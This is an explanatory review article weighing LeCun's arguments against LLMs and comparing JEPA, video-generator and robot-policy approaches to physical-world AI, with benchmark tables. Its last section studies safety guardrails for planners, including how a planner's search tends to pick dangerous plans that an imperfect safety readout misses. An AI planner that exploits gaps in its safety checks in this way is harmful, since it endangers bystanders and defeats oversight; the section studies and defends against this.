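| Length of answer (tokens) | Correct if errors are permanent | On track at the end if errors can be repaired |
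|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 91% |

In the first column, one wrong token anywhere spoils the answer, while in the second only the final result counts. The second measure is usually the one that matters for a program that has to pass its tests. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that must match a reference token for token, where a single error is fatal, from ordinary language, where an error becomes fatal only when the model settles on a wrong meaning and can't get back to the right one.

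The 10% recovery rate is invented for the example, so it doesn't show whether real models recover at all. An early critique of LeCun's argument, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, attributed the problem to the training data. A model that has only read finished books has few examples of how to continue after its own mistakes. Teaching it to recover would take an enormous collection of model errors with corrections, which, according to the post, would probably never exist. Reinforcement learning has since provided a substitute, in which the model practises on its own attempts, including those that begin badly, and is rewarded for reaching the right answer.

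In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one commenter considered the matter settled because a model that reasons in writing can write a wrong answer and then correct it. That refutes the claim that errors can only accumulate. Another participant defended a version of LeCun's argument that does not depend on the formula, arguing that the longer a model writes, the less its text resembles anything people wrote, and the more it has to rely on generalization to stay coherent. This version predicts that models will do worst in fields where people publish their conclusions but not their false starts. Scientific papers were the example given, but mathematics also fits the description, so the mathematical results of 2026 count against this version.

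Self-correction isn't reliable either. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes how models fix an error when someone else appears to have made it, but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%, so the models evidently could find the mistake but needed a prompt to do so. An external check, such as running the code or using a proof checker, avoids the problem where one is available.

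#### The same problem in a JEPA

LeCun's slides describe a planner that applies its world model "auto-regressively in representation space". A JEPA's errors can therefore build up over a rollout much as an LLM's can, which is partly why flat planners fail on long tasks.

The remedies are also similar. A robot replans from a new camera image after every few actions, and a coding agent writes a few lines, runs the tests and reads the result. Both use new outside information to stop errors from growing. Compounding errors are therefore no reason to prefer a JEPA to an LLM, and it's odd that LeCun and his co-authors still make that argument.

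### Can LLMs foresee the consequences of their actions?

LeCun's third, more substantial argument is that almost no AI agents can predict what their actions will do, even though nearly everyone in AI is talking about agents. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as calling this "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one. In his slides, he describes LLM agents as mapping a state straight to an action, with no reasoning and no way to imagine the effects.

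The second half of that description was already out of date in April 2026. A reasoning model can predict that deleting a file will break another program, and then choose a different command. It makes this prediction in words instead of in a separate world model, and the prediction may be wrong, but it affects what the model does next.

#### What the agents can do

METR's **time horizon** is the best-known measure of how well LLM agents handle long tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then tests a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and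 about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too cautious.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

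These numbers are imprecise. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the individual figures.

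The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, and that the human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee would often be faster.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

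In 2026, LLM-based systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Finding a long proof differs from planning physical actions, but both involve choosing steps for what they make possible much later.

#### Screens and kitchens

LeCun doesn't deny these abilities. In Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is far harder to predict (IT之家, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). At RAISE, he said that LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026). As evidence, he points out that people still can't buy a car that drives itself anywhere or a robot that can do the housework a ten-year-old can.

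Code and kitchens differ in how easily mistakes can be undone, as well as in predictability. When a program crashes, a coding agent can usually restore the old version and try something else within seconds, so it can often find out what an action does by taking it. A robot can't restore a broken glass, and an engineer can't let an agent experiment with a running jet engine. A model that predicts consequences is therefore much more useful where trying things out is slow, expensive or dangerous.

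That is a good argument for world models in industry and robotics, the markets AMI has chosen. It doesn't show that LLMs can't plan or that a JEPA is the right kind of world model. AMI hasn't produced a domestic robot either, and the missing self-driving car counts against every approach to AI, including LeCun's.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun also argues that the LLM labs are wrong to aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object that human intelligence isn't general, and that it seems general to people only because they don't notice the tasks they are hopeless at. Even Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, loses to ordinary chess software, which suggests to them that humans are bad at chess.

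They propose a different goal, **superhuman adaptable intelligence** (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by a list of what it can already do, because developers can always train a system on whatever is on the list.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have rejected the premise, saying the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory and can solve only a tiny share of all possible problems. Both statements can be true. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general" and has little bearing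 on which architecture will work.

#### One model or many?

The paper's case for specialization matters more in practice. The LLM labs put most of their effort into a few models meant to do nearly everything, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues think "the AI that folds our proteins" should not also fold the laundry. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

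The theorem only weakly supports this, because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern, while the tasks people care about have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. They also count a model as specialized if it sends different inputs to different parts of its network, as Google's Gemini models do. By that definition, one large model that writes code and proves theorems would fit their position as well as two separate models would, which makes the position hard to test.

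#### Who adapts faster?

Speed of learning is sensible to measure, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't specify a test or say how to decide which tasks are useful. Speed could be measured in examples, hours of practice or computation, and these measures could rank systems differently.

Dupoux and colleagues write that current AI models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. Engineers in effect do the learning by choosing the data, designing the rewards and retraining the model when the world changes. An LLM can learn a new file format from an explanation in its prompt and use it for the rest of the session, but its weights stay the same. Unless software saves notes for it, the next session starts without that knowledge.

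Most JEPAs have the same limitation. Dupoux and colleagues list I-JEPA and V-JEPA as examples of System A. They say that such systems need human experts to prepare the data and the training task, can't decide what to learn next, and have trouble telling causes from correlations. *AdaJEPA*, which updates its weights while it plans, is an exception.

The results for adaptation are also mixed. V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in two laboratories from which it had no training data, which is the kind of success LeCun has in mind. But LeWorldModel could hardly push a block into place when the background colour changed. LeCun's preferred measure is how quickly a system learns a new skill, but nobody has compared a JEPA with an LLM-based system on the same skill, so JEPAs have not yet been shown to do better.

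Goldfeder and colleagues believe that self-supervised learning and world models would help achieve SAI, but say that SAI doesn't require a particular architecture. Their examples of promising world models include Google DeepMind's Genie 2 and Dreamer 4 as well as JEPA.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

LeCun makes two claims about LLMs that should be assessed separately. The weak claim is that LLMs trained mainly on language are not enough for the physical world. The strong claim is that they are a "dead end". That phrase appears in the headline of his January 2026 interview with The New York Times, which the Courant Institute's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes. At Brown, he said that the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS".

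The weak claim is well supported, and many people at the LLM labs seem to agree with it. Google DeepMind has a special model for physical reasoning, which it wouldn't need if its general models were good enough. Tom Zahavy, a researcher there, has argued that AI systems should be able to develop physical intuition by running embodied simulations in virtual environments before they derive formulas or write code. IT之家 presented this as an echo of LeCun's view. Zahavy also argued that LLMs lack the creative leaps of human genius, though the proofs of 2026 make that harder to defend.

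In March, Dupoux and colleagues added that Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who both helped build OpenAI's early models, had suggested that simply making LLMs larger may be bringing diminishing returns. The rapid progress since then suggests that the labs can still improve their models, although much of that progress comes from reinforcement learning rather than more text.

Other researchers at the labs reject the strong claim. In a debate covered by The Decoder, the physicist and Google researcher Adam Brown defended the potential of the current LLM architecture, while LeCun said the way it makes predictions was the fundamental problem.

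None of LeCun's four arguments establishes the strong claim. The data argument applies to models that learn only from text, and the error argument applies to models that can't correct themselves. Agents have made long plans in software, and the argument about adaptation is untested. LLMs could also help researchers find whatever architecture the physical world requires. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If that is even roughly right, "dead end" would be a poor description of LLMs even if LeCun is right about their limits.

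The strong claim is also becoming harder to test, because a 2026 model may learn from video, practise by reinforcement learning and use a simulator, and still be called an LLM. If such a system clears a dinner table, the labs will say that an LLM did it, and LeCun will probably say that they had to add a world model. His own forecast, which he gave to the Brown audience, was that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

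Gary Marcus disagrees with both sides. Like LeCun, he thinks LLMs lack a proper model of the world. In his 2020 paper "The Next Decade in AI", he argued that robust AI needs explicit internal models that a system can inspect and update. But he faults LeCun for refusing to use the symbolic methods of older AI research. LeCun wants systems to learn their representations from data, without rules written by people.

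Recent results partly support Marcus. The block-moving planner from Delft did much worse without its hand-written rules, and many of the LLM labs' best results in mathematics and software depend on symbolic tools such as proof checkers and compilers. But in both cases the neural network still learned most of what it needed from data, so these systems are closer to a compromise than to the explicit world models Marcus has called for.

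## How do rival approaches to the physical world compare?

Several companies share LeCun's goal of building machines that can predict and act in the physical world, but they use methods he has advised researchers to drop. Some build generative world models, which produce video or three-dimensional scenes. Others train robot policies, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. During 2026 the two groups began to combine their methods, and a few of the newest robot policies also use parts of JEPA.

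### How generative world models work

Nvidia's Cosmos models are fairly typical. They learn from web video by a method called flow matching, which NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a long guide to robot models, credits with much of the recent progress in video generation. An autoencoder first compresses the video into a code. In Wan 2.2, an open video model from Alibaba that many robotics groups build on, each position in the code stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. Training then mixes the code *y* with random noise *ε*:

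*y*(*τ*) = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τy*

At *τ* = 0 this is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the clean code. A network *v* learns the direction from the noise to the code by reducing

‖*v*(*y*(*τ*), *τ*, *c*) − (*y* − *ε*)‖²

where *c* is whatever the model may use as a guide, such as earlier frames, a written description or an action. To make a video, the program starts from noise, follows the network's directions in small steps and decodes the result.

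Nvidia intends the videos from its Cosmos models partly as training material for robots and other machines. A planner can also use such a model directly, by generating a video for each candidate action and choosing the action whose video ends closest to the goal.

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person or an AI agent can move around in. The first Genie generated two-dimensional games. It learned from internet videos without a record of the players' actions, by inferring latent actions from the changes between frames. Genie 2 could keep a world going for up to 20 seconds, and Genie 3 made the worlds respond in real time.

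*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version of Google DeepMind's world model on 27 October. Users can change the weather or add characters by typing, and the model generates sound as well as pictures. 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, reported that scenes stay consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, gives a shorter limit of around a minute of continuous interaction and warns that objects and details can drift.

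An agent can practise inside these worlds. Google gave its game-playing agent SIMA goals in Genie 3, which did not receive the goals and only simulated the results of SIMA's actions, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. In a robot experiment that Google showed for Genie 4, the language model Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan in several steps, and Genie 4 received each step as a caption and generated video of a humanoid robot playing a board game. The captions are not motor commands, so the experiment doesn't show that a real robot could make those movements.

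The Dreamer models, also from Google DeepMind, were built to train agents. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next state and the reward, and this repeats for a number of steps. Training then adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. The finished policy acts without searching, so Dreamer already does something close to the last part of LeCun's Mode 2, in which planning trains a fast policy. Wang and colleagues note that DreamerV3 trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and that an earlier version learned on a real robot.

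Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, predicts video codes by removing noise. It learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing, without playing the game itself during training. Finding diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one game in 100, but no JEPA planner has completed a task nearly as long.

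World Labs' Marble model generates three-dimensional scenes that persist while people explore and edit them, so they avoid the drift that affects Genie. Engineers would have to add a physics engine before a robot could practise in them.

### Can a video generator simulate a coin toss?

Agents trained in a generated world will learn its mistakes, so its accuracy matters. *WorldBench* (2026) pointed out in January that developers presented Cosmos and Genie as accurate enough to supply simulated data, although almost nobody had tested this. Two benchmarks from August tested other generators and the latest version of Cosmos.

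In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether video generators produce the right range of outcomes. They gave 11 models a picture and an action, such as tossing a coin, and had each generate 50 videos from the same input. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, recorded how each video ended.

In 25 of the 50 scenes, the correct probabilities *q* are known. The error is the total variation distance between these and the model's frequencies *p*:

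½ × the sum over all outcomes *y* of |*p*(*y*) − *q*(*y*)|

A model that produces heads 70% of the time has an error of 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the other 25 scenes, such as a bowling ball hitting pins, nobody can calculate the probabilities, so the score is the share of possible outcomes that appeared at least once. A scene counted only if at least 20 of its 50 videos had a readable ending.

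| Generator | Average error (0 is perfect) | Scenes that counted (%) | Possible outcomes produced (%) | Scenes that counted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 20.5 | 80 | 55.2 | 92 |
| MiniMax H3 | 24.2 | 68 | 48.7 | 92 |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.1 | 24 | 71.7 | 72 |
| Seedance 2 | 30.5 | 100 | 50.9 | 84 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 35.4 | 88 | 41.8 | 100 |

The average error across all 11 models was 31.2. Pu and colleagues calculated that perfect simulators would score below 9.22 in 99% of such tests, so chance can't explain an average that high. Mistakes by the automatic judge might explain a little of it, since the judge agreed with people on 81% of the videos in which both found a clear outcome.

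In a further experiment, Pu and colleagues trained five versions of Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils, each with a different mix of falls to the left and right. A pencil balanced upright should fall left half the time, and one already leaning left should always fall left. When 80% of the training videos showed a fall to the left, the leaning pencil always fell left, but so did almost every upright one. When 20% did, the upright pencil came closest to an even split, but the leaning pencil fell to the right half the time. No version got both right, because the models learned how often pencils fall left but very little about how the lean affects the fall.

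Even when the prompt asked for a particular outcome, the four generators tested this way produced it in only 38–58% of videos.

These results support LeCun's view that realistic video is not evidence of a good world model. They don't support JEPA, however, because most JEPA predictors, with exceptions such as S-JEPA, give only one answer for each action, and a predictor that always gives the same side of a fair coin would have an error of 50.

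### Worlds that don't react

*WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated worlds respond sensibly to what happens in them. For example, a character told only to "move forward" should climb any stairs ahead, and a chair in the way should either move or block the character. The benchmark has 1,474 cases and covers 20 models.

Of the nine models in the interaction tests, seven take instructions in words and two, WorldPlay and LingBot-World, take key presses like those in a video game. The table gives the best score out of 100 in each group.

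| Task | Controlled by key presses | Controlled by words |
|---|---|---|
| Move the character as instructed | 55.5 | 37.3 |
| Adapt its movement to stairs and slopes | 27.5 | 64.4 |
| Make an object react when touched | 33.8 | 76.0 |
| Make people nearby react | 60.4 | 85.1 |
| Continue a physical process, such as a fall or a swing | 33.4 | 63.8 |

Generators that follow actions more precisely tend to leave the world unchanged, and sometimes let the character walk straight through an object, while those that predict consequences better are harder to control. This is a problem for planning with a generator, because a planner needs to specify an exact action and then rely on the predicted consequences.

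Better picture quality did not mean better task performance. Among the models controlled by text, Kling 2.5 had the highest average visual score and the lowest average task score.

The difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks. Some commercial systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating the video, so the idea that the chair should move may have come from a language model. The judge, GPT-5.5, also received only ten frames per video on most of the interaction tasks, though its scores had a correlation of about 0.86 with people's. Neither Genie nor Cosmos was among the 20 models, and the strongest generators of late 2026 might do better.

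### Robot policies that start from language

A **vision-language-action model** (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs the robot's next movements. It doesn't predict the consequences of those movements, so it works in what LeCun called Mode 1 in his 2022 paper.

Developers build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from enormous numbers of images and texts, and training it further on recordings of people operating robots. Most current VLAs add a second network that uses flow matching to generate a short sequence of motor commands (an action chunk) all at once.

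This further training can damage what the model learned in earlier training. NVIDIA describes two remedies. One is to turn movements into tokens, which suits a model trained to predict tokens. The other is to continue training on images and text while preventing the movement network's errors from changing the language model.

RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots with open-ended tasks and gives them chess-style ratings, gives some idea of how much this matters. In April 2026, Pi-0, the first model from the startup Physical Intelligence, had a rating of 1475. A version that used movement tokens had 1592, and Pi-0.5, which combines several improvements, had 1622.

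VLAs still have trouble connecting words to movements. Instructions rarely specify exactly which object to act on in a cluttered scene, or how the result should look. A policy may instead learn to rely on accidental features of the recordings, such as the background.

### Adding a video model

A **world action model** (WAM) starts from a pretrained video model instead. Researchers hope a model that can already generate video of a hand picking up a mug will have less to learn from robot recordings.

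NVIDIA informally tested Google's Veo 3.1, a video model with no special training for robots. Given one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster, it generated a smooth video of the arm reaching for the lever and then picking up an orange. But the arm never pushed the lever fully down, and its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand. Such a model needs further training before it can control anything.

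WAMs use the video model in several ways:

- UniPi, from 2023, generates a video of the task and then infers the actions that would produce it. A second network, *I*, takes the present and a later frame and outputs *a* = *I*(*o*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊ₖ). LingBot-VA is a modern version, trained on 16,000 hours of robot recordings.
- DreamZero removes noise from the future video and the actions together, in a single network.
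- Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but skips this step when it controls the robot.

DreamZero had a RoboArena rating of 1750 in April, 128 points above Pi-0.5. If the ratings work as they do in chess, DreamZero would win about two out of three comparisons with Pi-0.5. It was trained on a single collection of robot recordings, Droid, without the extra stage of training on many kinds of robot that some rivals use. Its rating is the best real-world result for a generative approach in this comparison, but the video model may not be the reason, because the policies also differ in size and training. NVIDIA, which helped develop DreamZero, acknowledges that clean matched comparisons are missing.

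Zhang and others tested LingBot-VA, Cosmos Policy and Pi-0.5 in simulation under the same disturbances, a comparison NVIDIA also describes. They found that WAMs could be robust without as broad a mix of training data as VLAs use.

The newest systems combine both approaches. Pi-0.7 uses a world model to generate a picture of each intermediate goal, and a VLA then moves the robot towards it. V-JEPA 2-AC needed a person to supply such pictures. Physical Intelligence reports that generated pictures made training faster and were necessary for some tasks in which the robot had to act against patterns in its training data. Cortex 2.0, from the robotics company Sereact, generates several possible futures as compressed codes, scores them for progress, risk and efficiency, and acts on the best. This closely resembles LeCun's Mode 2, except that it uses a generative model.

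### JEPA inside a robot policy

JEPA can also supply part of a policy. *Vision-Predictor-Action* describes two recent designs. JEPA-VLA feeds representations from a frozen video JEPA into an existing VLA. VLA-JEPA trains the policy to predict future representations as well as actions.

Being-H0.7, a larger example, trains a network with two branches. A frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder turns future frames into representations, which the first branch compresses into a small set of numbers. The second branch receives only what the robot would know at the time and learns to produce matching numbers. Developers remove the first branch after training, and the finished policy uses a prediction of what is about to happen without generating video. Being-H0.7 learned from 200,000 hours of first-person human video and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

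NVIDIA calls the early results of such hybrids promising, but they don't show how much JEPA contributes. Measuring that would require training the same policy with and without the JEPA features.

*Vision-Predictor-Action* also presents a policy in which a small JEPA predictor replaces the language model that usually generates the actions. The policy has fewer than 20 million trainable weights and takes 10–14 milliseconds per decision on a laptop-class chip. On LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks, it succeeded in 40% of 200 attempts with two cameras and in 10.5% with one. Earlier policies do better on the same tasks. The result comes from a single training run, so for now it shows only that the design can work.

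### Speed and success on the same tasks

The most direct comparison between a JEPA and a video generator is still the 2025 experiment described earlier, in which V-JEPA 2-AC planned much faster than Cosmos and handled a cup far better. But the experiment used an early Cosmos model, which had to generate a separate video for each candidate action.

WAMs avoid most of this cost, because they generate one future and its actions instead of comparing hundreds.

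| System | What it computes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, as a planner (2025) | Videos for many candidate actions | 4 minutes |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Representations for many candidate actions | 16 seconds |
| S-JEPA | Scores for 288 candidate plans | 1.2 seconds |
| WAMs that generate video | One future and an action chunk | 0.6–0.8 seconds |
| Pi-0.5 (VLA) | An action chunk | 0.2 seconds |

The times come from different experiments and possibly different hardware, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Still, V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Cosmos does not extend to the generative systems that robot developers now use. Predicting representations takes much less computation when a system has to compare many actions, which a policy does not need to do.

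One advantage of JEPA planners is that they can learn from failed attempts and aimless movements, because their training data only has to show what each action did. VLAs learn mostly by imitation, so they need recordings of people doing the task well. This advantage matters for machines that nobody can demonstrate a task on, though the comparison above doesn't test it.

V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo, a policy older than Pi-0.5 and DreamZero. None of the four policies in NVIDIA's RoboArena comparison is a JEPA planner. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from Droid recordings of the same type of arm that DreamZero used, so a direct test should be feasible.

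### Is LeCun right about generative models?

LeCun's claim that token-based models "simply do not work" with sensor data no longer reasonably describes generative models in general, at least for camera images. Genie 4 generates a responsive world in real time, and a policy built on a video generator led the robot ratings that NVIDIA reported in April.

A narrower claim is better supported, which is that video generators are still unreliable simulators, especially when objects touch, when several outcomes are possible, or when a scene lasts more than a minute or two. Wang and colleagues argue that generators fail because they learn the patterns in their training videos and not the physical laws behind them. But V-JEPA 2 also learns from patterns in video, and it scored at most a few points above chance on IntPhys 2.

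It is also not clear that generators need vastly more compute to train. NVIDIA estimates that training a 14-billion-weight video model and turning it into a WAM takes at least 5.1 × 10²² operations, based on an assumed amount of training video. One A100 processor running at 40% of its top speed would need about 13 years, roughly twice as long as for V-JEPA 2. Because the estimate is a minimum, the real difference is probably larger. NVIDIA estimates that a complete small VLA, including its language model, takes about a seventh as much compute to train as the WAM.

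A fair comparison would train a JEPA and a video generator on the same video and robot recordings, with equal compute, and test both on real robots, as planners and as parts of a policy. The controlled comparison of V-JEPA with pixel prediction tested only recognition, and the robot comparisons used models that differed in almost every other way too.

There is also very little evidence on the data AMI cares about most, such as the temperatures, pressures and vibrations that sensors measure in a jet engine. PAWBench, WorldExam and RoboArena all rely on cameras, and good results with video are weak evidence of whether a generator or a JEPA would predict these measurements better.

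## Would a system built this way be controllable and safe?

AMI Labs promises systems that are "controllable and safe", for uses where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". LeCun expects AI of this kind to be safe by construction, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He considers LLMs intrinsically unsafe, according to the description of PodRocket's May 2026 interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*.

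LeCun argues that designers shape an LLM mostly in training, and in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with Google's James Manyika, he says there will always be questions that the training did not cover. On his account, a planner computes a cost every time it acts, so designers can add a term for anything they want the planner to avoid, and that term also applies in situations it was not trained for.

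The contrast is slightly overstated, because companies that run LLM agents also put checks around the model, such as limits on which files it can open. But these checks usually just block an action, whereas a guardrail cost also steers the search towards an acceptable alternative.

### A robot, a cup and a bystander

In LeCun's slides, the task cost applies to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to the predicted states along the way. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

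*F* = *T*(*ŝ*ₙ) + the sum over all steps *t* and guardrails *j* of *w*ⱼ*G*ⱼ(*ŝ*ₜ)

where *T* is the task cost, *G*ⱼ is a guardrail cost and *w*ⱼ is its weight.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup while a person stands nearby. The task cost is the number of seconds the robot takes. The only guardrail cost is how far the arm reaches into a 50-centimetre zone around the person, *G* = max(0, 0.5 − distance in metres).

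A direct path takes 4 seconds, and the predicted distances are 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 metres. The guardrail costs are therefore 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.6. A detour takes 7 seconds and stays outside the zone.

| Guardrail weight | Cost of the direct path | Cost of the detour | The planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Direct path |
| 2 | 5.2 | 7.0 | Direct path |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.0 | Detour |

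Any weight above 5 makes the robot go around the person. But if a chair blocks the detour and the next-best one takes 12 seconds, the robot takes the direct path again, even with a weight of 10. A large enough gain elsewhere can always outweigh a weighted penalty for danger.

Under a **hard constraint**, the planner minimizes *T* but rejects every plan in which a predicted distance is below 0.5 metres, however low its *T*. Sometimes no plan will pass, so the robot needs a safe fallback, such as stopping. AMI says on its website that plans are "subject to safety guardrails", which sounds like a hard constraint, but LeCun's slides show the guardrails as cost terms. The difference matters a lot for a claim that the system is safe by construction.

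The weighted penalty and the hard constraint both rely on predicted distances. If the world model wrongly predicts that the person will step back half a metre, the direct path incurs no penalty, so the planner chooses it whatever the weight. The path also satisfies the hard constraint.

### What a guardrail needs to know

Designers have to train a readout to compute a quantity such as the distance to the nearest person from a JEPA's representation, usually using labelled examples. The readout can work only if the representation contains the relevant information. LeWorldModel's representation contains almost no information about how the gripper is rotated, so a system using it would have very little information for applying a rule against pointing a knife at someone.

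*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when safety-relevant information is missing. A real robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The safety system failed 85% of the time with only an ordinary camera, but lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it also had an infrared camera.

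A routine accuracy check could easily have missed this problem. A readout from the ordinary camera's representation classified 87% of moments correctly, but most moments were safe. When safe and unsafe moments counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%.

In a second experiment, the arm tipped an opaque bottle of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

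The wax experiment used a Dreamer model, and the rice experiment used a model similar to DINO-WM. The information was missing from the images, so any JEPA trained on the same images would probably have the same trouble. A JEPA may also drop details because they are hard to predict, and these may include the early signs of an accident.

The planner's search makes small errors in the guardrail more dangerous, just as it exploits errors in the world model. Suppose the guardrail's readout misses 1% of dangerous plans, and 1,000 of the plans the planner considers are dangerous shortcuts. About ten of them will look safe. Those ten are also likely to be among the fastest, so a planner that picks the fastest plan that looks safe will probably pick one of them.

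### Tests of safety limits

*Pixels to Proofs* reports some of the clearest numbers on constraints in a JEPA's representation space. The researchers trained a classifier on labelled images to recognize forbidden states, then compared three planners on simulated tasks. The first had no constraint, the second had to keep its predicted states out of the forbidden region, and the third also had to leave a margin for prediction error.

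| Task and limit | No constraint (% safe) | Constraint on predictions (% safe) | Constraint with error margin (% safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm: respect a limit on one joint's angle | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Moving a cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 0 | 25–31 | 94 |
| Two arms holding a rope: avoid an obstacle | 54 | 69–78 | 100 |

The cube result shows why a hard constraint isn't enough by itself. The planner's predictions stayed within the limit, but the real gripper still went too high in most attempts.

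To set the margin, the researchers used **conformal prediction**. They measured the model's errors on held-out data, found a bound that covered a chosen share of them, and treated every new prediction as uncertain by that much. The extra caution reduced success on the rope task, where the safest planner reached the goal in 89% of attempts and the unconstrained one always did.

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, applied a similar idea to parking simulated vehicles with a frozen LeWorldModel:

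1. A readout turns each predicted sequence of representations into a path for the vehicle, and another network marks the obstacles in the current overhead image.
2. Conformal prediction, using 1,000 held-out drives, widens the path to cover likely errors.
3. A program checks whether the vehicle could follow the first part of the plan and then stop, without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. For a tractor-trailer, it also checks that the trailer doesn't jackknife.
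4. It extends that part step by step and keeps the longest version that passes. The rest of the plan becomes a safe stop.
5. It repeats the check on the final plan, because the average of several safe plans can be unsafe.

They compared this shield with a planner that only added a large penalty when it predicted a collision. Each setting had 96 attempts.

| Setting | Penalty only: parked (%) | Penalty only: unsafe (%) | Shield: parked (%) | Shield: unsafe (%) |
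|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 29.2 | 36.5 | 84.4 | 0 |
| Tractor-trailer | 35.4 | 41.7 | 82.3 | 0 |
| Car, photorealistic scene | 57.3 | 12.5 | 99.0 | 0 |

The two planners also differ in how they predict danger, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a hard constraint. In a cleaner comparison that removed only the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer attempts became unsafe.

The study also supports LeCun's criticism of systems that depend on training alone. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues trained an Nvidia vision-language-action model further on the car task. It parked every time in situations copied from its training data. In new situations, it parked only 15.6% of the time, and 77.1% of its attempts were unsafe.

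No violations in 288 attempts is a very good result, but it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The obstacles never moved, and the margin covered errors in the vehicle's predicted motion but not in the map of obstacles. The statistical guarantees in both studies also hold only if errors during planning resemble those in the held-out data, which may not be true when a planner searches for unusual plans.

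*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) states that "the JEPA world model does not provide a safety guarantee". In its design, the JEPA ranks possible actions by progress and risk, and a separate program with an exact description of the robot can veto any of them. If the program vetoes them all, the robot stops, backs up, plans again or calls a person.

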